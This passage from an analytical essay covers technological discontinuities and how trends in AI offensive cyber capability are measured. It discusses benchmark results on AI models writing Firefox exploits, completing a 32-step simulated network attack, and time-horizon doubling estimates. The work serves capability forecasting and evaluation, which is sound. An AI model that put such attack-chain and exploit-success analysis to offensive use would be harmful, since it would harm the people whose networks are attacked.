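| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

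Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a jump caused by a new physical principle. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had improved from half the power of TNT per unit weight to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. Based on these rounded figures, an exponential trend would have taken about 5,600 more years to reach that level, which is in the same range as AI Impacts' estimate, and a linear trend would have taken about three million.

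Fission only partly explains the jump. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. By the time scientists realised such a weapon was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material, which is itself a threshold. A forecaster might have seen signs of these factors by following physics and military budgets, but not from the explosives data alone.

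The jumps from the first transatlantic flight and the first intercontinental missile had a different cause. Both technologies had improved steadily for a long time, but their progress didn't show up in the record until they could cross an ocean. The Wright brothers' first plane could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. Instead, planes got faster for 16 years without affecting the transatlantic speed record. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a modified bomber in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the best liner.

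Physics made a jump in missile speed almost unavoidable. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must reach a certain speed to cover a given distance. Crossing the Atlantic at its narrowest takes about 7,000 knots, which was hundreds of years ahead of the trend in the late 1950s, so any missile that could make the crossing then had to break the speed record by a wide margin.

The telegraph cables combine the two causes. Electricity carried messages far faster than any ship, but telegraphs had already worked on land for years, so the principle wasn't new in 1858. The obstacle was crossing the ocean. After the first cable failed, it took eight years to lay a second that worked, mostly for lack of support. Grace suggests that the persistence of one businessman, Cyrus Field, who raised money for all five attempts, may have moved the date by years. But he could have had little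 effect on the size of the jump, which depended on how slow ships were. A forecaster in 1855 could perhaps have predicted a huge leap in message speed, but not its date to within a decade.

The remaining jumps had more to do with what people wanted to build. The height of the tallest structures rose from 5 metres to 13 over about seven thousand years, and then the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5. The Great Eastern seems to have been built because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought an enormous ship was a good idea. Germany built the Paris Gun, which fired shells about 25 miles into the air, largely to frighten Parisians. The gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city, and Grace thinks it possible that engineers could have built one much earlier if anyone had seen a use for it. The cause is less clear for the George Washington Bridge, which relied on a new theory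 of bridge design but also crossed water that many people wanted to cross.

Such records depend on ambition and money as well as technical ability. If engineers could have built something for decades but nobody paid for it, the past trend understates what was possible, and a single decision can produce an apparent leap. The ten events also may not be fully independent. For example, the Great Eastern laid the second telegraph cable after failing as a passenger ship. Grace found no plausible way for one jump to have caused the other, but wondered whether the period simply suited ambitious loners.

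### What happened after a jump

Many of these record-breakers had little immediate use. The first telegraph cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Early versions of a new technology are often poor because their makers concentrate on getting it to work at all and put off everything else. Nuclear weapons are an exception, since the first ones could be used in war immediately.

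Rapid improvement often follows. In 15 of AI Impacts' 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Besides the jet-powered cars, which came just before a nearly hundredfold rise in the pace of land speed records, AI Impacts lists several examples:

- The record for aircraft speed had been rising by 16 miles per hour a year. From 1956, when a British jet called the Fairey Delta 2 arrived 19 years ahead of trend, it rose by 129 a year.
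- The brightness of artificial light had been growing by about half a percent a year until argon flashes appeared in 1943. Over the next 65 years, mostly thanks to lasers, it grew by an average of 90% a year.
- Book production in Western Europe had doubled every 104 years before the printing press and doubled every 43 years afterwards.

Superconductors are materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough. From 1911, the highest temperature at which any known material did this rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year, and the accepted theory seemed to rule out anything much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 a ceramic reached roughly that level, 26 years ahead of trend. The next year a related material passed 90 kelvin, a gain that AI Impacts equates to 140 years of progress at the old pace. The smaller jump therefore gave about a year's warning of the much larger one. Similar materials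 raised the record to about 125 kelvin by 1988, and the average pace after the jump was 5.7 kelvin a year.

Grace warns that the link between jumps and faster progress was a quick observation that needs checking. Of the 15 trends whose pace changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the same time. That figure is easily mistaken for how often a change of pace follows a jump, which is what anyone who has just seen a jump needs to know. Twenty trends had jumps, so at least 14 of those 20, or 70%, had a change of pace that coincided with one. That share is high, but many trends had several jumps, and nobody has reported how many of the 88 jumps led to lasting acceleration.

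Progress was less sustained after jumps that came mainly from a decision to build something huge. After Djoser, the Egyptians built four successively taller pyramids in about a century, the last reaching 146.5 metres. Then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. Shipbuilders took about forty years to surpass the Great Eastern. By contrast, planes kept getting faster after 1919, and researchers kept finding superconductors that worked at higher temperatures after 1987. Ten events are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a new method would leave more obvious improvements for others to make than an extravagant project would.

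### Smooth curves or irregular steps

Management researchers have studied the same question with commercial products. The traditional view is that a technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, and then leveling off near its limits. Others think that performance stays flat and then steps up. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James et al., 2012) compared the two views, collecting historical records with a method Sood and Tellis had used in 2005.

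The study that introduced the Step And Wait model compared it with eight other forecasting methods. The data were the best performance of any product on sale each year for 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory and car batteries. The study held back the last five years of data and tested how well each method predicted them. Step And Wait estimates the size of the next step and the length of the next wait by combining the technology's own past with the typical pattern of the other technologies.

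Step And Wait had a median error of 0.20 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.27 to 0.31 for the S-shaped curves and 0.45 for steady exponential growth. A naive forecast of no change for five years had an error of 0.24, lower than that of every smooth curve. With added information such as the number of competing technologies, Step And Wait's error fell to 0.13, while no alternative got below 0.30. Step And Wait was the best or joint best method for only ten of the 25 technologies.

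The way Sood and colleagues collected their data probably contributed to the steps they found. If researchers record only the best product on sale, recorded performance stays flat between releases, even if engineers improve the technology in the laboratory every week. Sood and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed no minor improvements between steps. They also had no data on research spending, which seems to have mattered in several of the historical jumps.

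Irregular steps are much more common than discontinuities. LED lighting, for example, improved by about 40% in a typical step, with an average of 3.6 years between steps. A typical step after an average wait brings the progress that the trend predicts, so it is zero years early under AI Impacts' formula. To be ten years early after the same wait, LEDs would have had to improve about 3.6-fold in one step. The two bodies of research are therefore compatible, because progress is often uneven but most steps are too small or come too late to count as discontinuities.

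Sood and colleagues also found that technologies with more rivals tended to improve in smaller steps, with longer waits between them. One explanation they offer is that rivals divide a limited supply of money and researchers. That would fit with concentrated efforts such as the Manhattan Project having produced some of the biggest jumps, but the study shows only a correlation within six markets.

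### Two computer worms

The speed at which computer worms spread may have jumped between 2001 and 2003. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. On 19 July 2001, the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers, and the number infected doubled about every 37 minutes. On 25 January 2003, the number infected by the Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds in its early phase, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). Slammer reached more than 90% of the vulnerable computers within ten minutes.

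Slammer spread about 260 times as fast as Code Red, which is eight doublings of speed in a year and a half. But calculating a discontinuity requires a past rate of progress, and a single earlier worm isn't enough to establish one.

How early Slammer was depends on the earlier trend in worm speed. It was at least ten years early if the speed of the fastest worms had been doubling every 17 months or more slowly, but only about six months early if that speed had been doubling every three months. Reliable data on how quickly each earlier worm's infections doubled might settle the question, though people who write worms have different goals and many probably never tried to make theirs fast.

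Slammer brought no jump in the number of computers infected. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, counted at least 75,000 victims and thought the true number was probably still lower than Code Red's. Slammer also involved no advance in finding weaknesses. A security researcher had discovered the flaw it exploited in July 2002, and Microsoft had released a patch before the flaw became public. Three of the paper's authors had predicted on theoretical grounds that worms this fast were possible.

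Slammer spread too fast for system administrators to react in time. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every vulnerable computer.

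## How the choice of metric makes progress look sudden or smooth

Some technologies, like the Slammer worm, stand out on one metric and show little or no jump on another. To look for a pattern, AI Impacts sorted its 38 trends by how closely each metric matched what people wanted from the technology.

In AI Impacts' scheme, a feature, such as a ship's size, is a desirable characteristic that falls well short of the technology's whole purpose. A performance proxy, such as the amount of cotton one worker can clean in a day, comes close to that purpose. A value proxy, such as the price of a book, approximates the technology's overall value. AI Impacts also separated metrics for products people use from technical metrics, which track basic physical quantities such as a lamp's brightness.

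| Type of metric | Trends | With any discontinuity of ten years or more | With a large discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | 16 | 13 (81%) | 11 (69%) |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 (50%) | 3 (38%) |
| Performance of a product | 6 | 2 (33%) | 0 |
| All other types | 8 | 1 (13%) | 1 (13%) |

Nuclear weapons were a sudden advance when measured by weight, but not clearly when measured by cost. In 1945, they raised the energy of explosives per unit of weight by the equivalent of 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, which mattered to an air force that had to fit a bomb into a plane. AI Impacts found no clear jump in the cost-effectiveness of explosives, although its evidence on cost is weak.

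One proposed explanation is that people work hardest to improve what they value most. By the time anyone measures progress, they have already made the easy improvements, so the remaining gains come in small steps. Fewer people try to maximise any single feature, so someone who tries may find large gains still available. The Great Eastern fits this explanation well, because Brunel wanted size when most shipowners wanted profit. Nuclear weapons fit it less well, since armies had wanted more powerful explosives for centuries.

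Trade-offs could produce the same pattern. A builder can often improve one feature by sacrificing others, and a measure of overall value would count the sacrifice. The Great Eastern fits both explanations, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

The samples are small, with 13 of 16 trends for product features (81%) and 2 of 6 for performance measures (33%). If the type of metric made no difference, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Four of the 16 product features appear to measure the height of structures, and counting them as one trend raises that probability to about 9%.

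The difference in large discontinuities, 11 out of 16 against none out of 6, is harder to attribute to chance. But the count of none seems to exclude the two doubtful thousand-year jumps in early cotton gins, even though cotton cleaned per worker is a performance proxy. Structure heights also have long records, which allow far more time for a jump than a few decades of data on a modern product. The pattern is plausible, but the percentages are too rough to use as base rates for a new metric.

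If effort is the right explanation, jumps should be more likely in skills that AI developers aren't directly trying to improve. Exploit development was apparently such a skill in early 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to write exploits, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The explanation would apply less to hacking once developers started training models for it directly.

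### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers have also debated how metrics affect apparent jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They plotted test scores against the computation used to train each model. On many tests, scores stayed close to random guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply.

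In a test of simple arithmetic, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as many. On Word in Context, a test of understanding word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers thought the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than chance without a major change of design, using roughly eight times as much computation as a smaller PaLM model.

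Emergence in this sense is measured across model sizes, whereas a discontinuity is measured over time. If developers scale up their models at a steady pace, an ability can emerge abruptly without arriving earlier than a forecaster expected.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring had created most of these jumps. Their argument starts from the probability, p, that a model gets one token right. This probability tends to rise smoothly as models grow. But an arithmetic test usually gives credit only when the whole answer is right, and if the answer has L tokens and the errors are independent:

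chance of a correct answer ≈ p^L

Suppose an answer has five digits and each digit is one token. A model that gets each digit right half the time gets the whole answer right only 3% of the time. At 80% per digit, it succeeds 33% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 77% of the time. Over the same range, the average number of wrong digits falls steadily, from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25.

Multiple-choice tests can also make steady progress look sudden. A model earns the mark if it assigns the highest probability to the correct option, so a small shift in probability can change its score on a question from zero to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which an underlying score rises steadily but the test records only whether that score has passed a threshold.

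Schaeffer and colleagues tested the effect of the metric on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the changes needed to correct each answer, progress with model size looked smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models did better than chance. A model that is right once in 400 tries will probably score zero on a test of 200 questions and appear to have no ability.

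Gaps in size between the models make the problem worse. Schaeffer and colleagues had access to four GPT-3 models, with 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so a gradual rise in performance between those two sizes would have looked like a leap.

Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Over 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent there appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the right answer, the jumps disappeared. They also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough metric.

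### How many tasks jumped

Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* gives a rough early base rate for jumps on single tasks. It includes 67 BIG-bench tasks, and the largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, was the first to do well on 25 of them. So at most about 12% of all BIG-bench tasks went from chance to well above it with the increase to that size.

A forecaster usually wants to know about tasks that no model can do yet, and the rate for those was higher. Wei and colleagues mention dozens of BIG-bench tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. If there were 40 such tasks, the largest PaLM succeeded on 25 of the 65 tasks that earlier models had failed, or 38%.

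The rate also depends heavily on the test. Wei's list includes 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In 44 of the 57, or 77%, including computer security, the first model to succeed was DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. MMLU uses the kind of scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised, and the smaller Chinchilla model on the list had a tenth as many parameters. The high figure therefore probably reflects the test and the gap between models more than sudden learning.

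PaLM's average score across BIG-bench rose much more regularly than its scores on some individual tasks. Clark (2022), in *Import AI 291*, quotes Google's finding that overall performance followed a log-linear trend, meaning that each time the model's size was multiplied by the same factor, the score rose by about the same number of points. Jumps on individual tasks happened at different sizes and largely averaged out. A forecast for one hacking task should therefore allow a greater chance of a jump than a forecast for an average of many tasks.

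### What later research found

Some of the jumps remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked performance on MMLU and a similar exam, C-Eval, during training, using accuracy, the Brier score and the probability that the model gave to the correct option. All three began to improve markedly once the model's average prediction error on its training text fell below a certain level. Researchers may be able to predict when other models will reach that level, but only after they have found it.

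Luck can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in the random choices made at the start of training. When the models had to add longer numbers, their results fell into two separate clusters, even on a continuous measure of error. If that also happens in large models, some of the difference between one release and the next may be due to chance.

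Critics have also objected to the score Schaeffer and colleagues used to identify jumps, an existing measure that divides the total improvement by the size of a typical step between models. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total improvement is 85 points and the typical step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5. This is below Schaeffer and colleagues' threshold for emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump. The survey also reports that several tasks, including some translation tasks, still show jumps under the alternative metrics.

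By November 2026, the evidence supported a position between the two sides. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all, because researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous metrics and inside models during training. It does not settle which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in how a model works.

A smooth metric helps forecast a jump only if forecasters can measure it before the jump and know what level leads to success. Per-digit accuracy meets both conditions in arithmetic, but few hacking tests have an equivalent metric.

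### A 32-step attack

Tests that score complete attacks have the same mathematics as tests that score complete sums. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as in AISI's range The Last Ones, and a model performs each step independently with the same reliability. The chance of completing the attack is that reliability raised to the 32nd power, which is about 3% when the reliability is 90% and about 38% when it is 97%.

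| If each step succeeds | 90% of the time | 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks completed | 3.4% | 38% |
| Average steps completed before the first failure | 8.7 | 20.1 |
| Average attempts per completed attack | 29 | 2.7 |

A gain of seven percentage points in the reliability of each step makes completed attacks eleven times as common, but the average number of steps completed only slightly more than doubles. Testers would describe this as a breakthrough if they reported completed attacks, but as modest progress if they reported the reliability of single steps.

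The steps of a real attack are unlikely to be independent. A password that the model finds early can make several later steps easy, and a wrong idea about the network can make them all fail. In the extreme case, a model either understands the network and completes every step or misunderstands it and completes none, so 90% reliability per step would mean that 90% of attacks succeeded. Even if the steps were independent, a model that could make two independent attempts at each one would raise its reliability per step from 90% to 99%, and completed attacks would rise from 3% to about 72%.

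Steps also differ in difficulty. A model that always completes 31 steps but manages the other one only 3% of the time has an average reliability of 97%, yet it completes only 3% of attacks, not the 38% it would complete if every step were 97% reliable. If the next model can do the hard step 90% of the time, completed attacks will jump to 90% and the average reliability will barely change. The jump reflects a real gain in one skill, and forecasters who tracked only the average would have had no warning of it.

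AISI's results offer weak evidence of such obstacles. Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview, averaged 16 of the 32 steps. If the steps were independent and equally hard, and each attempt ended at the first failure, a model with that average would complete all 32 steps in about 22% of attempts. Opus 4.6 did so in none of its ten attempts, although ten is too few to rule out bad luck.

The jump in completed attacks matters to a victim even when it comes entirely from multiplication. An intruder who completes 28 steps but never reaches the customer database can't steal it, so the company cares about completed attacks, which are eleven times as common in this example.

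How much the improvement helps an attacker depends on the consequences of failure. With the older model's 3.4% success rate per attempt, someone who can try 20 times without consequences has an even chance of success. The better model gives a 61% chance in two attempts. On an unmonitored network, it therefore mainly saves a patient attacker time and money. If each failure risks setting off an alarm, the improvement matters much more, because the older model's failures would usually expose the attacker before an attempt succeeded.

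### Two exploits or 181

In 2026, Anthropic compared two models' ability to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs web-page code, and Mozilla, the browser's maker, fixed them in the next version. Carlini and colleagues reported that Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

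Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reports that the repeated test had 250 trials, five for each of 50 categories of crash. A trial scored 0 for no progress, 0.5 for a crash that the model could partly control, and 1 for running code of its choice. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, and other protections, so a full score did not amount to a successful attack on an ordinary user.

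The original two successes came from the earlier run, which raises the question of whether the comparison is fair. It seems to be. *Firefox 147*, an online summary that reads values from Anthropic's chart, gives Opus 4.6 a full success rate of 0.8% in the new test, which is again two out of 250. The same summary puts Opus 4.6 at 15.2% when partial control also counts. These figures allow several descriptions of the same improvement:

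| Measure | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits | 2 | 181 | about 90 times as many |
| Success rate | 0.8% | 72.4% | up 71.6 percentage points |
| Trials without a working exploit | 248 | 69 | 72% fewer |
| Odds of success | 1 to 124 | 2.6 to 1 | about 325 times higher |
| Log-odds of success | −4.8 | +1.0 | up 5.8 |
| Trials with at least partial control | 38 | 210 | 5.5 times as many |
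| Average score per trial | 0.08 | 0.78 | about 10 times higher |

Odds are successes divided by failures, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Some testers prefer them to percentages. XBOW, a security company with its own benchmark, reports odds, which Epoch AI had to convert back to percentages for its analysis. Log-odds have the advantage of having no floor or ceiling. A rise from 50% to 60% and one from 89% to 99% both add ten points, but the second cuts failures from 11 in 100 to one and is about six times as large in log-odds.

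Log-odds are unreliable when successes are rare. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded four times instead of two, the odds would have improved about 160-fold instead of 325-fold, and with one success they would have improved about 650-fold. The true success rate behind two successes in 250 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.9%, so the rate may have risen anywhere from 25-fold to 750-fold. The rise in percentage points is much more certain, at about 70 in every case.

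All-or-nothing scoring could explain part of the jump. An exploit usually combines several pieces, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview's ability to combine them into complete attacks as a main concern. If a Firefox exploit needed 20 independent pieces, the success rate on each piece would only have to rise from about 79% to 98% to produce the overall rise from 0.8% to 72.4%. With five pieces, it would have to rise from about 38% to 94%. Nobody has published the number of pieces or how often the models got each one right.

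The partial scores are a better check. They rise from 15% to 84%, so the jump doesn't come only from requiring a complete exploit, although partial control is itself a lower threshold.

Anthropic also found that almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws, whichever category of crash the model started from. It repeated the test without those flaws. According to *Section 3*, another summary of the system card, the new chart shows that Mythos Preview's full success rate fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, or from 181 exploits to 11. Its rate of at least partial control stayed at about 85%, compared with 7.6% for Opus 4.6.

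The improvement in partial control therefore survived both a more lenient score and the removal of the two easiest targets, but the count of 181 did not. That count mostly reflects Mythos Preview's ability to exploit either of two particular flaws repeatedly. The 250 trials give a precise success rate for this set of flaws but much weaker evidence about browser flaws in general. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview used four different flaws to run its own code and Opus 4.6 used one, which makes the advance look smaller still.

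The measured gap between the same two models varies across other tests. On CyberGym, Anthropic reported a rise from 67% to 83%, which multiplies the odds of success by 2.4. On Cybench, an older set of capture-the-flag puzzles, both models scored 100%, so the test could not show any difference.

Carlini and colleagues also ran models once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, and Mythos Preview caused 595. At the highest level, complete control of the program, Opus 4.6 had no successes and Mythos Preview had ten. Counting minor crashes makes the ability look as if it slightly more than doubled, while counting only complete control makes it look as if it appeared from nothing, and no growth rate can be calculated from a starting count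 of zero.

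## How trend lines for AI offensive cyber capability are built

Percentage scores work poorly for long trend lines because weak models score zero and strong ones reach the maximum. Researchers therefore convert results to a scale that lets them compare models released years apart. The two main scales for hacking are the time horizon, which expresses ability as the length of task a model can complete, and Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI, which combines scores from about fifteen benchmarks into an index.

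### From timed tasks to a doubling time

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model can complete with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, developed the measure for software work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, ranging from identifying a type of file by its name, which takes three seconds, to programming jobs that take many hours. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and estimated the length of 21 others.

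The length of a timed task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Each AI model then tries each task about eight times, and the researchers fit a logistic curve to its results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The researchers choose the h and β that best match the model's record of passes and failures. If β is 1, the odds of success are h ÷ t. A model with a one-hour horizon then has an 80% chance of success (odds of 4 to 1) on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) on a four-hour task.

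The 80% horizon comes from the same curve:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

When β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

The last step is to plot the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve, which is a straight line in logarithms:

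ln(horizon) = a + b × release date

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ b

On METR's software tasks, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, so the choice of success rate changed the height of the trend line but barely affected its slope.

Counting doublings then shows how early a new model is:

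months early = doubling time × log₂(measured horizon ÷ horizon on the line)

A model with four times the expected horizon is 16 months ahead of trend if the horizon doubles every eight months, but only about nine months ahead if it doubles every 4.7 months. A faster baseline therefore makes jumps smaller when they are measured in months. It also predicts a longer horizon for the new model, which reduces the measured jump further.

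METR (2026) pointed out, in a note on the method's limitations, that a horizon measures the human labour a model can replace and that models that succeed are usually much faster than people. A long horizon therefore does not mean that the model works unattended for that long.

### Three sets of estimates for hacking

In mid-2025, software engineer Sean Peters applied METR's method to hacking in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*. He combined five benchmarks with 552 tasks in total. The shortest were terminal commands that an expert can type in about a second, and the longest was a competition puzzle that took the first successful team 25 hours. He found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every five months since 2019 and had reached six minutes.

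Peters paid for the tests himself, which limited him to one attempt per task. He had records of human performance for only the 40 puzzles in the Cybench set, and estimated most other task lengths with help from an AI model. A small model, o4-mini, did slightly better than the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a result he thought was most likely due to chance.

The six-minute horizon was about a tenth of what METR had found for software. One likely reason is that Peters's puzzle times came from the fastest teams in international competitions, while METR timed ordinary professionals. A puzzle that an elite team solves in 30 minutes might take a working professional several hours, but a model that solves it gets credit for only 30 minutes. Peters also suspected that hacking is harder for models because one wrong step can ruin an exploit without giving useful feedback.

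Peters and Jack Payne then planned a larger study with more benchmarks, repeated attempts and time estimates from a security professional. Peters later wrote on the funding site Manifund that the project had led to Lyptus Research, a non-profit, and to a study with ten security professionals. That study used seven benchmarks, adding CVE-Bench and CyberGym so that the long tasks no longer all came from competitions. It also produced a set of 291 tasks with time estimates that the ten professionals helped calibrate.

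According to the Lyptus results quoted in *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026), the horizon doubled every 9.8 months across leading models released since 2019, and every 5.7 months across those released since 2024. The newest models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines. Those figures are for a budget of two million tokens, and a larger budget gave a much longer horizon, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

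AISI uses its own collection of short, self-contained hacking tasks and focuses on the 80% horizon. In November 2025, it estimated a doubling time of eight months at both 50% and 80% reliability, a figure published in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By February 2026, its estimate at 80% was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

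| Estimate | Where the task lengths came from | Success rate | Models released | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues (software) | Mostly timed experts | 50% | 2019 to early 2025 | 6.8 months |
| Peters | Mostly AI-assisted estimates | 50% | 2019 to mid-2025 | About 5 months |
| Lyptus, long period | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | 50% | 2019 to early 2026 | 9.8 months |
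| Lyptus, recent period | The same | 50% | 2024 to early 2026 | 5.7 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Over a third timed, the rest expert estimates | 50% and 80% | Start date not stated | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | The same | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |

The doubling times estimated for recent models are fairly close, at 4.7 and 5.7 months. The long-run estimates disagree much more, and the oldest models seem largely responsible. Lyptus put the horizon of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at 30 seconds, while METR put it at two seconds. Peters's trend line reaches six minutes in June 2025 and doubles every five months, which implies a horizon of about 0.03 seconds for GPT-2, shorter than any task in his collection. GPT-2 was not built to follow instructions or use tools, and Peters assigned it a score of zero on the puzzles. It makes little sense to let such a model influence a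 forecast for 2026, so the recent doubling times are the better baseline.

The levels also differ between studies, so joining one study's results to another's can create a false jump. Extending Peters's line by eight months, to early 2026, gives a horizon of about 18 minutes. Lyptus measured more than three hours for models from that time, around ten times as much. Most of the difference probably comes from the new tasks and time estimates rather than a sudden advance in those eight months.

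AISI's and Lyptus's estimates are closer when compared at the same success rate. AISI put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. If METR's ratio between 50% and 80% horizons for software also holds for hacking, the model's 50% horizon is roughly 65 to 95 minutes. Extrapolating back from Lyptus's figure of 3.2 hours at its recent growth rate gives just under two hours for the same month. This rough check suggests that the two groups are measuring something similar.

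### How uncertain the horizons are

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At METR's recent doubling time of about 131 days, the lower end is about six months of progress below the estimate and the upper end about nine months above it. A single model's result could therefore look like a serious delay or a large jump if considered alone.

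The confidence intervals for each model's horizon come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample from the existing tasks and attempts and refits the curve. They are wide mainly because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty for AI. If the original task set happens to be easy, every model's horizon comes out too long, so the errors partly cancel when researchers compare models. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single horizon.

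The errors cancel less well for the newest models, because only their estimates depend heavily on the longest tasks. AISI has just six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. A model that could solve 80% of all possible tasks of that length would still solve all six in a random selection about 26% of the time. A perfect score therefore doesn't show whether a model's 80% horizon is around eight hours or far longer.

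Horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. In a March analysis of its own method, METR (2026) altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the original fit, a few failures on very easy tasks had made the logistic curve less steep, which raised the estimate at the long end. Reasonable alternative curves cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

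Errors in the task lengths are harder to correct. METR found that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of about four. The longest recorded lengths are likely to be overestimates, because a task can rank among the longest either by being long or by having an inflated estimate. METR's rough correction would shorten the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

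An error that affects every task by the same proportion doesn't change the doubling time. If all the experts took twice as long as they should have, for example, every horizon would double, but the time between doublings would stay the same. The doubling time will be wrong if the error grows with task length. Suppose horizons appear to have grown from one minute to 512 minutes in 45 months, which is nine doublings, or one every five months. If the tasks labelled as 512 minutes really take 256, there were only eight doublings, and the doubling time is 5.6 months. This is a particular concern for AISI's trend because AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks.

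The same proportional increase in task length may not always bring the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, and difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

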